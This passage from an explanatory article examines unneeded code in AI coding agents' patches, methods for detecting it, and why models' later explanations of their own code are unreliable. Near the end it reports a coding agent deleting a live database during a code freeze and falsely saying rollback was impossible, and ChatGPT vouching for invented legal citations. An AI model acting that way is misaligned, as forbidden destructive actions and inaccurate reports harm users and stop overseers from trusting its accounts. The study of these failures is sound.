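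The results for individual models depend just as much on the oracle used. With the task tests, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and only three Gemini Flash models left more. With the stronger oracle, 12 models left more than developers and none left less.

On DeepSWE, where Goel and colleagues used only the task tests for this comparison, agents and developers had similar scores (0.797 and 0.785). The patches had about six times as many units as those for SWE-bench Verified, and code made up 58% of the extra edits. On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, only about half of the code units in developers' patches were needed to pass the tests, but this isn't good evidence that the other half was useless.

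An earlier study of human-written code found something similar. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) took 28,808 methods that the tests of 21 Java projects run, and emptied them one at a time. For 2,540 of them (9%), no test failed. Developers often know about such gaps in their tests and don't mind them. When the researchers went through 101 of these methods with developers from three projects, the developers thought only 30 were worth testing better.

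### Better models don't leave less

On SWE-bench Verified, a model's success rate had almost no relation to its necessity precision. The rank correlation was −0.10, where 0 means no relation and −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of problems (80.6% and 81.4%), but Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code units per solved problem and Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23.

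On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The correlation was still −0.52 when Goel and colleagues compared models on the same tasks, so it is not fully explained by stronger models solving harder tasks that require more code. The exact size of the correlation is uncertain because it is based on 17 models, several of them closely related. Still, these results give little reason to expect unneeded code to disappear as models get better at passing tests.

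Passing tests also doesn't show that a patch is good enough to merge. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025.

### Are the agents' own tests useful?

Most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified were tests, so Goel and colleagues checked the quality of those tests with mutation testing. This method deliberately puts small bugs into a program to see whether the tests detect them. Each altered copy of the program, called a mutant, has one change, such as `<=` in place of `<` or a deleted statement. A test detects a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant.

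Artificial bugs are a reasonable substitute for real ones. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real bugs in five programs and found that tests that detected more artificial bugs also tended to detect more real ones.

Goel and colleagues created 1,962 mutants of agents' code for 271 problems:

| Tests | All mutants detected | In needed code | In unneeded code |
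|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% | 73.2% | 31.2% |
| The benchmark's tests | 77.1% | 83.4% | 31.2% |

The agents' tests also detected 102 (22.7%) of the mutants that the benchmark's tests had missed. Many of these extra edits are therefore worth keeping, although a test for an unrequested rule also makes that rule seem needed.

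The last column shows that the benchmark's tests can detect bugs in a piece of code even when they pass without it. This is probably because a damaged line can crash the program even where a missing line would do no harm. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found an extreme case in jsoup, a library for processing web pages. The tests detected all 69 mutants of one method because every mutant crashed, but they still passed when the researchers emptied the method. Detecting bugs in code is therefore not evidence that the program needs it.

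### When removing one unit at a time misleads

Suppose an agent adds two checks to an online shop. Check A rejects negative quantities when a customer submits an order, and check B does the same just before the shop saves the order. The only relevant test submits an order for −1 items and passes if this produces an error.

| Check A | Check B | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Passes |
| Removed | Kept | Passes |
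| Kept | Removed | Passes |
| Removed | Removed | Fails |

Suppose a shop's program has two checks, and either one alone is enough to reject negative orders. Delta Residue Attribution reverts each check separately and classifies both as unneeded, because the remaining check still rejects those orders. But the program needs one of them, and if a maintainer trusted the result and deleted both, the shop would accept negative orders.

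Removal can also produce the opposite error, where unneeded code counts as needed. Suppose the agent adds an unrequested export function and a menu entry that refers to it. Removing only the function makes the program crash when it builds the menu, so the function counts as needed. Yet the tests would pass with both removed.

Testing every combination of units would avoid both errors, but a patch with 20 units has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, while testing each unit separately takes only 20 runs. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* addresses the same problem in delta debugging, on which this method builds. Delta debugging shrinks an input that makes a program fail. In one case, it reduced 896 lines of a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to a single line. It stops when removing any one remaining piece would make the failure disappear. Zeller calls such a result 1-minimal and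 notes that removing two or more pieces together might still shrink it. A patch with a necessity precision of 1 is likewise 1-minimal.

Redundant pairs like the two checks seem to be rare. When Goel and colleagues removed together all the units that the stronger oracle had classified as unneeded, 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed. That experiment cannot detect cases like the export function, because it keeps every unit classified as needed. TRIM can find some of them because it tries to remove whole attempts and whole files before individual edits.

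The units can also be too large. A new function is usually one continuous block of new lines, so the method keeps or removes it as a whole. All 24 lines of `toHeaderValue` would count as needed if any test called the function, and the method would never try removing only the slash replacement inside it. For additions like this, the 11% figure could be too low, even though weak tests raise it.

Despite these problems, removing a unit of code is more informative than measuring its size. An agent's edits are more suspicious when they lie outside the functions that the developer changed. Goel and colleagues found that unneeded units were more likely to lie outside those functions, whereas a unit's size was no better than chance at predicting whether it did. But only 43% of the unneeded units were outside those functions, and no human reviewer has yet judged whether the rest should be removed.

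### Removing unneeded code automatically

An agent at work doesn't have the benchmark's tests, so Goel and colleagues tried three ways of cleaning up patches without them.

The simplest approach is to stop the agent when its own tests first pass. In 3,031 runs, the agent had kept editing after that point. Undoing the later edits removed only 2% of the code units, because most of the unneeded code was already there when the tests passed.

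The second is a self-audit, in which a model sees the problem description and its finished patch and must justify every change or drop it. The third, pruning, removes each unit in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests still pass. The project's existing tests can also be used as an additional check. Because removed units stay out while later ones are tested, pruning would delete only one of the two checks in the online shop.

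| Method | Unneeded units removed | Share of removed units that were unneeded | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning, agent's tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning, agent's and existing tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |
| Only units chosen by both audit and pruning | 27.1% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

In these figures, the stronger oracle determines which units count as unneeded. Pruning finds nearly twice as much unneeded code as the audit, but more than half of the code it removes is needed. It removes needed code mostly because neither set of tests covers that code. About one patch in nine stopped solving the problem after pruning, which is too many for most users to accept for tidier code.

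The audit covered 6,345 patches, but pruning was possible for only 2,495, because the other runs had no suitable test command or their tests did not pass reliably. Removing code only when both methods agree is about as safe as using the audit alone, but it leaves nearly three quarters of the unneeded code in place.

Mathai and colleagues also found that agents are not good at shrinking patches. They gave patches for Linux kernel bugs to Gemini 3 Flash, along with a way to test them. The model shortened the patches by 2.1% to 13.4%, depending on which agent had written them and what information it received. It removed the most when it was given only the record of the original run, but 25.5% to 44.9% of those results were unusable, for example because the bug had returned or the patch had grown.

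### What a surviving justification is worth

In the self-audit, models did better than guessing. Among units not needed to pass the task tests, they dropped 40.5% of those that added behaviour missing from the developer's patch, but only 14.7% of those whose behaviour was also in that patch. Models could therefore recognise, to some extent, what the problem required without seeing the developer's solution.

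The model was supposed to drop anything it couldn't justify, but 1,478 of the 2,291 unneeded units survived the audit. Some of the justifications may be correct. In the `parse_date` example, a model might say the type check protects the function from input that isn't text. If another part of the program sometimes passes a number, that is a good reason to keep the check, even though no test covers it.

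The same justification could be a rationalization, since a model could write that sentence even if no other part of the program ever passed a number. The audit did not include the record of the run, and three of the original models were unavailable, so a related model did the auditing for each. Even a model with access to its earlier work can be wrong about why it wrote something.

Goel and colleagues measured which units the models dropped but did not check whether the reasons for keeping the others were true. To verify the reason given for the type check, someone would have to search the program for a caller that passes something other than text.

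## Finding unexplained code with coverage, comparison and review

Besides removing code and rerunning the tests, developers can look for unexplained additions by recording which lines run, comparing the program with the request, generating the program again, or asking a reviewer. Researchers have mostly used these other methods to find wrong code, so most of the results apply only indirectly to unrequested code, and none is a detection rate for hallucinated functionality.

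### Code that never runs

A coverage tool runs a program's tests and reports which parts of the program they did not execute. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists several kinds of coverage. Function coverage records whether each function ran, statement coverage whether each statement ran, and branch coverage whether each outcome of a decision occurred. Condition coverage records whether each true-or-false expression took both values.

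Statement coverage can miss code that never runs. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a short function that converts Celsius to Kelvin. If an option called `interval` is on, the function returns the number unchanged, because a difference of one degree is the same on both scales. Its last line checks the option again: `return celsius + 273.15 if not interval else celsius`. Two tests, one with the option on and one with it off, run every statement. But the `else` part can never run, because the function has already returned whenever the option is on. Condition coverage would flag this, since `not interval` is true every time the last line runs.

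A coverage report shows only that no test ran the code. NASA lists four possible explanations:

- The code does something essential that no requirement mentions.
- A requirement covers the code, but nobody wrote a test for it.
- The code traces to no requirement and the software doesn't need it.
- The code is for a different configuration of the system.

Someone has to work out which of these applies. The padding branch in `toHeaderValue` doesn't fit any of them well, because it has a clear purpose but no input can trigger it.

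Dead-code analysis automates some of this reasoning. It searches the source code, without running it, for statements that no path can reach or values that nothing uses. A statement directly after a `return` is easy to find. The padding branch is much harder, because the tool would have to determine which characters the first step deletes. No tool can decide for every program whether a given line can run, so one that reports only provably dead code will miss some. A tool that reports more than that may flag a function that only outside software calls.

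Neither method would find the slash replacement, which runs and changes the output. Coverage is also less informative when a model writes both the code and the tests, because those tests tend to run whatever the model added.

Aviation engineers reduce this problem by deriving the tests from the requirements instead of the code. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, says coverage analysis measures how complete such tests are and helps show "the absence of unintended function". In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, an Electronic Design interview about the standard for airborne software, Romanski says that if these tests don't run some of the code, the likely explanation is either that the requirements are incomplete or that the software does something beyond them.

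Measuring coverage while running requirement-based tests would probably have exposed the filter in the lint rule. The designer wanted broad detection, so the tests would contain many suspicious patterns and require a report for each. If the filter discarded one of them, a test would fail. If it discarded none, the coverage tool would flag the code that discards findings as never run. Coverage could still miss the slash replacement if the model wrote it as a single call, because that call runs on every input, even when there is no slash to replace.

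### Matching behaviour to requirements

A more direct method is to compare the program with its specification. The reviewer lists the requirements and the code's behaviours, then tries to match each behaviour to a requirement. Any behaviour without a match may be unrequested. The need for a safe header value explains why `toHeaderValue` deletes line breaks and encodes special characters, but not why it replaces slashes.

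This can find code that runs and passes every test, but only if both lists are detailed enough. A reviewer who summarises the function as "cleans and encodes the text" will overlook the slash replacement. An incomplete list of requirements makes useful behaviour look unrequested.

Language models can make such comparisons quickly, but early results were poor. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested three models on more than 700 examples from three benchmarks. They asked the models whether each program met its description. The right answer was always yes, because the programs were known to be correct.

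They started with three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest also asked for a corrected program if the answer was no. They then tried two other prompts that did not ask for a correction. The obligations prompt has the model list what the code must do and check each item. The behaviour prompt has it summarise what the program should do, describe separately what the code does, and compare the two. The table shows how many correct programs each model accepted on the HumanEval benchmark.

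| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 52.4% | 59.1% | 78.0% |
| With explanation | 22.0% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| With explanation and correction | 11.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| Obligations | 72.0% | 67.7% | 82.9% |
| Behaviour | 85.4% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 89% of the correct programs. Jin and Chen attribute this to over-correction, in which a model asked to explain and fix code assumes that something is wrong with it. This is plausible, and Zhan and colleagues' models similarly edited programs that needed no repair. But the effect was much smaller for the other two models, and on the MBPP benchmark Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted more programs when it had to explain its answer.

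Across the three benchmarks, the alternative prompts did better than the yes-or-no prompt in 14 of 18 comparisons and worse in three. The largest drop was for GPT-4o on MBPP, where the obligations prompt reduced acceptance from 63.7% to 48.3%.

All three models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the experiment's design. Because every program was correct, a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The results therefore measure false alarms and don't show whether a model would detect an extra feature. The obligations prompt seems poorly suited to detecting extra features, since a program can meet every obligation and still do something more. The behaviour prompt is more promising because it has the model list what the code does.

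The self-audits by Goel and colleagues are more recent and more relevant, but they too left most of the unneeded code in place.

### Generating the program again

If a model added a feature because of an unlikely random draw, most other attempts at the same request should lack it. In resampling, the model writes many programs for one request, a tool runs them all on the same inputs, and any behaviour that appears in only a few is suspicious.

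Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, used resampling to decide when to trust generated code. For each task, they collected 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o also wrote test inputs, but not expected outputs, because those could have been wrong. The researchers grouped programs whose outputs matched on every input. Their system returned a program from the largest group if that group was large enough, and otherwise gave no answer.

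On LiveCodeBench, a collection of difficult programming problems, about 65% of individual programs were wrong. The system answered 36.8% of the tasks with a 2% error rate at one threshold, and 15.6% with no errors at a stricter one. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same tasks, but the improvement is still large.

The inputs have to trigger the unusual behaviour. If two programs differ on a share δ of possible inputs, the chance that m random inputs all miss the difference is:

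(1 − δ)ᵐ

If one input in 20 contained a slash, 20 random inputs would miss the slash replacement 36% of the time, while 100 inputs would miss it less than 1% of the time. Optional features are harder to detect. In the earlier example of a date parser, strict mode is off by default, so a tool that only calls `parse_date(text)` would get the same output with or without the feature, however many inputs it tried.

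Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, explain what disagreement between programs can prove. Let I be the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a random input, and E the probability that a generated program's output is wrong. If two programs disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so:

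I ≤ 2E

In experiments with 16 models, generating ten programs per task revealed about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, with no false alarms. Generating 50 programs raised this share by eight percentage points.

The guarantee against false alarms requires each input to have only one correct output. That is reasonable for a programming exercise but not for a request such as "save the report", which doesn't specify the file format. Disagreement between the programs then points to a gap in the request, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show that either program contains something unwanted.

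### Habits that every sample shares

Resampling fails when the model makes the same addition nearly every time. Suppose a model replaces slashes in 90% of its attempts at `toHeaderValue`, because similar functions in its training data did so. On average, nine of ten programs would contain the replacement, and the one without it would look unusual. In 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰), all ten would contain it and nothing would look unusual.

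Errors follow this pattern too. Only four wrong answers passed Ravuri and Amarasinghe's threshold on HumanEval, and in each case the model had misunderstood the description. Adding one clarifying sentence to each description corrected all four. For another programming problem, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time and made one particular mistake 23% of the time. Voting among 100 programs would therefore usually select a program with that mistake.

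Having the same model write a specification doesn't necessarily help. For that problem, 73% of GPT-4o's specifications amounted to the same incomplete check, which accepted both the correct program and the common mistake. In another case, the specification repeated the program's error.

Dai and colleagues instead change the problem so that it probably needs a different algorithm, then check whether solutions to the two versions agree. They may, for example, ask for a program that works backwards from the output to the input. A model is less likely to make matching mistakes in both directions. The method increased the probability of choosing a correct program by 16% compared with methods such as generated tests and specifications.

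A similar check might work on `toHeaderValue`: request a decoder and test whether it recovers the original text from a header value. The input `a/b` would come back as `a_b`, so the check would flag the slash replacement no matter how often the model added it. It would also flag the removal of line breaks, which the function deletes for a good reason, so a person would still have to decide which losses were acceptable. A filter for lint findings has no natural inverse, so this check would not help there.

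Using several models should also expose some habits, but perhaps fewer than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among more accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. If this also applies to additions in code, a second model may not flag a pointless precaution because it would have written the same one.

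A second model can also introduce unrequested code, as the reviewer in Qiu and Gill's system did with the `read()` method.

### What human reviewers notice

Human reviewers can use knowledge that is missing from both the request and the code, such as who calls a function or what a customer once complained about. METR's study shows how much experienced maintainers can catch that tests miss. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for 95 problems, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They did not know which patches came from AI, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

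METR used that figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviews were. A model would score 50% if maintainers approved 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rates were about 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores.

The study doesn't report how many rejections concerned extra code. Maintainers chose between failure to solve the problem, damage to other code, poor code quality, and other reasons. Poor quality covered verbose code along with bad style and failure to follow the project's conventions. Unrelated edits had a category of their own only if they broke something. METR also deleted stray debugging files from the patches before the review, so the maintainers never judged them. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents with a normal review process might do better.

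Khojah and colleagues studied how people review code that they believe a model wrote. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations and tracked their eye movements as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some parts to a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that supposedly produced them. Different participants saw the same code with and without the labels, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

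Participants looked longer at labelled code, especially when it was complex. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent looking at one 25-line passage. However, their eyes jumped about the same distance between points. The researchers interpret shorter jumps as more thorough reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on the code without examining it in finer detail. Eye movements are an indirect measure, because a reviewer can think hard about one line without moving their eyes differently.

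One participant, a game developer, said that if a person had written something strangely complex, "there's probably a reason behind it", but the same code from an AI would immediately seem suspicious. Labeling code as AI-written might therefore encourage reviewers to question a line like the slash replacement.

Fourteen participants used the prompt in their reviews, and seven of them treated it at least partly as a requirement. These seven looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether they matched, which is an informal way of comparing code with a specification. The other seven used the prompt only to understand what the code did.

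The experiment can't show whether any of this helps reviewers find more unexplained code. The researchers planted faults in the files, including dead code and code for imagined future needs, but did not measure how many the participants found.

### Grading patches as a maintainer would

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgement into repeatable checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. A patch that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero. Other patches receive a weighted score for the criteria they meet.

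Some criteria check whether a patch changes more than it should. They can restrict which files the agent may change, limit the number of changed lines, or have a language model check that an edit stays within a certain function. These rules work well against a stray configuration file or a broad rewrite, but they would probably miss the slash replacement, which is small and lies inside the function the programmer wanted. A language model also reviews each patch for quality, and its success depends on whether the maintainer's instructions cover that kind of addition.

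The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original program and requires them to fail. This exposes tests that would pass without the agent's changes. But a test for an unrequested feature would also meet this requirement, because the original program doesn't have the feature.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. The best models therefore still have difficulty writing patches of the quality these maintainers want, but the scores combine many criteria and don't show how often extra code was the problem.

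The new version emphasizes thoroughness more, which means meeting conditions that the request and the existing code imply. If a request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. A strict comparison with the wording of the request would flag the second fix as an addition. A grader therefore has to distinguish implied work from excess, which is hardest with the protective code that models often add.

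Even accepted patches are an imperfect standard. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project originally accepted. Cognition's audits often found overlooked edge cases in the original patches, and in one case a security vulnerability.

### Why changed behaviour is hardest to judge

Unexplained code may never run, may run without affecting the result, or may change what the program does. The padding branch is an example of the first kind, a sort whose result nothing uses is an example of the second, and the slash replacement is an example of the third. The methods differ in which of these they can find:

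| Method | Never runs | Runs without effect | Changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Flags it, together with untested code | Misses it if a test runs it | Misses it if a test runs it |
| Dead-code analysis | Finds it if the tool can prove that no path leads there | Finds simple cases, such as unused values | Misses it |
| Comparison with requirements | Misses it if the list covers only what the program does | Usually misses it, as there is no visible behaviour to list | Finds it if both lists are detailed enough |
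| Resampling | Misses it, as outputs are the same | Misses it, as outputs are the same | Finds it if it is rare and an input triggers it |
| Review by a second model | May notice it | May notice it | May notice it, but may share the habit |
| Review by people | May notice it | May notice it | May notice it, but may assume it has a reason |

For the first two kinds, the original program P and a version P′ without the extra code give the same output on every possible input:

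P(x) = P′(x) for all x

Anyone who can prove that a piece of code doesn't affect the program's results can safely delete it, even if nobody knows why it was there. The proof may be difficult, but it doesn't require knowing what the user wanted.

If the code changes behaviour, at least one input produces different outputs with and without it. Finding such an input doesn't settle whether to keep the code. For the slash replacement, `a/b` is such an input, but the right output depends on what the receiving program expects and what the programmer wanted. Most of the unneeded code that Goel and colleagues probed was of this kind. A maintainer needs evidence of the intention behind such code. If the request and the project contain none, the obvious remaining step is to ask the model that wrote it.

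## Why asking the model afterwards often fails

"Why is this line here?" can be a question about what the line does, what purpose it could serve, or what caused the model to write it. The answers need different evidence, as the slash replacement in `toHeaderValue` illustrates:

| Question | Possible answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | It turns every slash and backslash into an underscore | The code |
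| What purpose could it serve? | It keeps folder names out of a proposed file name | The code, the rest of the project and general knowledge |
| What caused the model to write it? | A sentence in the request, a similar function nearby, or a habit from training | The original request, the files the model read and the computation itself |

A model can often answer the first two questions well by reading the code, as any competent programmer could, no matter who wrote it. The cause is harder to find because the finished program usually contains no sign of it.

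The wording of a model's answer rarely shows whether it describes a purpose the code could serve or the reason the model wrote it. "It replaces slashes so that nothing can read the value as a path" could be either, and a user who asked for the reason will probably take it as one. The self-audits by Goel and colleagues had a similar weakness, since a model could justify unneeded code by naming any plausible purpose.

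### What the model can still read

If the user asks about the code in the same session, the software normally sends the whole exchange again, so the model has the request, its earlier answers, the files it opened, and the internal states it computes from this text. In a new session, the model may have only the code. According to OpenAI's guide to conversation state, the company stores responses for 30 days by default, so a maintainer who asks three months later may have no conversation to send unless somebody saved it.

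The reasoning trace is often the best place to look for a reason, but it is also the part most likely to be missing. Developers' documentation divides a conversation into turns. One turn runs from the user's message to the model's final answer and includes every file the agent reads and every command it runs on the way. The trace stays available throughout the turn, because the agent needs it to continue its work. Asking "Why did you add this?" starts a new turn, and with many older models that is exactly when the trace disappears:

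| Models | What happens by default to reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | The service removes it, even if the developer sends it back |
| Other OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | The model does not receive it |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family | The model receives it if the history includes it |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, and Haiku up to 4.5 | The service removes it |
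| Claude Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models | The model receives it if the history includes it |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide written when o3 and o4-mini were new. The rest comes from OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and Anthropic's *Thinking*, as they stood in late 2026. The claim that a model forgets its reasoning as soon as it has answered was therefore accurate for many models in 2025 but is out of date for the newest ones.

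Even the newest models can lose the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that the service drops earlier reasoning after edits to the conversation history, after certain changes of model, and when the end user or organisation changes. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so switching from Fable to Opus before asking the question removes that reasoning. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* says that, with several recent models, only the account that created a trace or a linked account can use it. Anthropic introduced these checks to make distillation (training another model on Claude's output without permission) harder.

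When the account is the problem, the request still succeeds but the model answers without the old reasoning, which a colleague continuing someone else's saved session could easily miss. Long sessions are also vulnerable to compaction. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes how the service can summarise earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more. A summary that mentions the new function may well omit why the function replaces slashes.

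The user has access to even less of the reasoning than the model does. OpenAI and Anthropic don't show the raw reasoning. OpenAI provides summaries only if the developer requests them, and Anthropic's newer models also omit them by default. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries. Several recent Claude models may refuse a request to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer. If a model answers that it planned for file names, that claim may come from its trace or be made up, and the user usually can't compare it with the trace.

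### Reasons that survive, disappear or never existed

Sometimes the text still contains the reason the model wrote the code. In Qiu and Gill's astropy repair, for example, the record contains the reviewing agent's question that led to the `read()` method. A model with this record can point to that question, and a person can look it up. But a written reason is not always the full cause, because a trace can leave out something that influenced the code.

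In other cases the model wrote the reason down, but the record is gone. Suppose the trace behind `toHeaderValue` contained the sentence "This may end up in a file name." After the service removes the trace, the model may still give that explanation, because it is a sensible guess from web standards. The answer would be correct, but the model would have been just as likely to give it if the trace had never mentioned file names, so it adds little to what the code already suggests.

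There may also never have been a reason for the feature. In the invented example of a date parser, strict mode came from a random draw, not from anything anyone wanted the program to do. An honest answer would be that similar parsers often have such an option and that nothing in the request called for one. The model's answer is more likely to be that strict mode lets callers reject ambiguous dates, which is true but doesn't explain why the model added it.

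The model could give the same explanation, word for word, in all of these cases. When a model gives a sincere-sounding explanation without access to the real cause, researchers call it confabulation, a term from the study of human patients. In one experiment, a man whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated saw a chicken claw with the hemisphere that controls speech and a snowy scene with the other. He then chose a picture of a shovel with his left hand, which is controlled by the hemisphere that saw the snow. When asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His explanation was sincere and fit what the speaking hemisphere had seen, but the snow was the more likely cause of his choice.

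### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the problem goes deeper than missing records. Suppose a model has produced an output O, and the user asks for an explanation E. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model produces E by running again and predicting one token after another, as it did for O.
2. An explanation of how the model arrived at O would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the numbers it computed along the way).
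3. If the model can't use those facts when it writes E, then E can't reflect them.
4. E is therefore an output like any other, with no special authority over O.

Asking for an answer and an explanation together has the same problem. A request such as "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer" may improve the answer, because the model takes the whole request into account, but the explanation is still predicted text. Sarkar proposes calling such text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the process it seems to describe.

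The conclusion is weaker than the paper's title. It implies only that a model's explanation is not guaranteed to be right, though it may be. The conclusion also does not fully apply when the reason is still in the conversation, because the model can then quote that record without any insight into its own workings. The third step also depends on a condition. This condition clearly holds for training data, because nothing in a conversation records which old programs made a slash replacement likely, but it is less clear whether it holds for activations.

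Sarkar thinks these explanations can still be useful. People's explanations of their own behaviour help others decide what to do, even though they rarely describe neurons. For a user checking a generated spreadsheet formula, a description of what the formula does is more useful than a description of the model's internals. Sarkar suggests that when a user asks why the model produced an output, the software should warn that the model cannot explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against the output. For the slash replacement, this would mean asking the model for the best arguments for keeping the line and for deleting it, which it can give without being able to explain why it wrote the line.

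### Could a model replay its earlier computation?

In an intact session, a model does have some access to its earlier computation. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers and compute a state for every token in every layer. The state of token t in layer l depends only on that token and the ones before it:

h(t, l) = f(h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1))

This formula includes no later tokens. Adding a question at the end therefore leaves the states for the request and the code as they were when the model wrote the code, apart from tiny rounding differences. The model can draw on those states while it answers, so step three of Sarkar's argument isn't conclusive for activations.

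However, this is far from a replay. Each layer takes input only from the layer below it. In a model with 80 layers, later tokens can use a result from layer 60 only in layers 61 to 80, so they have only 20 layers to interpret a result that took 60 to compute. They can use a result from the last layer only through the token it produced. The random number that selected `strict` isn't stored in the text or in any of the model's states.

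The states also can't show who wrote the code. The formula computes them from the tokens alone, so they would be the same if a person had inserted the same line at the same place. The model would then draw the same conclusions from them about its reasons for writing the line, even though it hadn't written it.

Removing the reasoning trace also changes the states the model computes for the code, because the trace came before the code and influenced the state of every token in it. Switching to another model replaces those states entirely.

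Training may not teach a model to use this access either. Developers can reward explanations that people find clear and convincing, but they seldom know why the model wrote a given line of code, so they can't easily reward accurate explanations. The architecture allows some self-knowledge within a session, but only experiments can show how much of it models use.

### How the question affects the answer

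A model's explanation of its code depends partly on how the user words the question. A user might ask neutrally what the slash replacement is for, ask whether it is there to block attacks through folder names, or ask why the model added such a pointless line. The second question suggests a purpose and the third assumes the line has none, and a model can easily write a fluent answer that agrees with either.

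The evidence for this effect on explanations of code is mostly anecdotal. In the closest controlled experiment, by Jin and Chen, GPT-4o rejected far more correct programs when it was also asked for an explanation and a correction. The experiment measured verdicts on code, not explanations of why the model wrote it, and the effect was much weaker in other models.

A legal case from 2023 shows the danger of asking a model to confirm its own output. Lawyers in New York filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Sarkar recounts that one of the lawyers had tried to check them by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real. ChatGPT said that it was and that legal databases contained it. When the lawyer asked whether the other cases were fake, ChatGPT said those were real too. Its answers stayed consistent with its earlier, equally unreliable text, even when the lawyer's question suggested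 the opposite answer.

A model may also confess when a user pushes back. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using the coding agent of Replit, a browser-based programming platform, when the agent deleted a live company database. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent, when pushed, wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". Nothing in the published exchange connects this apparent explanation to the computation that led to the deletion, and a person might write the same thing after such a mistake.

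Another of the agent's answers was easier to check. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database, and that the rollback then worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a planning-only mode for the agent.

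The agent's false answer about the rollback concerned the platform rather than its own motives, and the incident involved an action rather than a puzzling line of code. But it still shows how to treat such answers. Lemkin could test the rollback claim by trying the rollback, but he had no similar way to test the agent's claim that it had panicked.

The Stack quotes a description of the rollback, apparently from Replit's documentation, that also lists database changes and the "AI conversation context" among the things restored. Anyone who may later want to find out why an agent did something should therefore save the conversation before rolling back.

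### Descriptions written right after the work

Coding agents also describe their work without being asked. When an agent submits a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), it usually writes a title and a description. It writes them at the end of the task, often with the request and much of its work still in context, so they should be more reliable than answers given months later.

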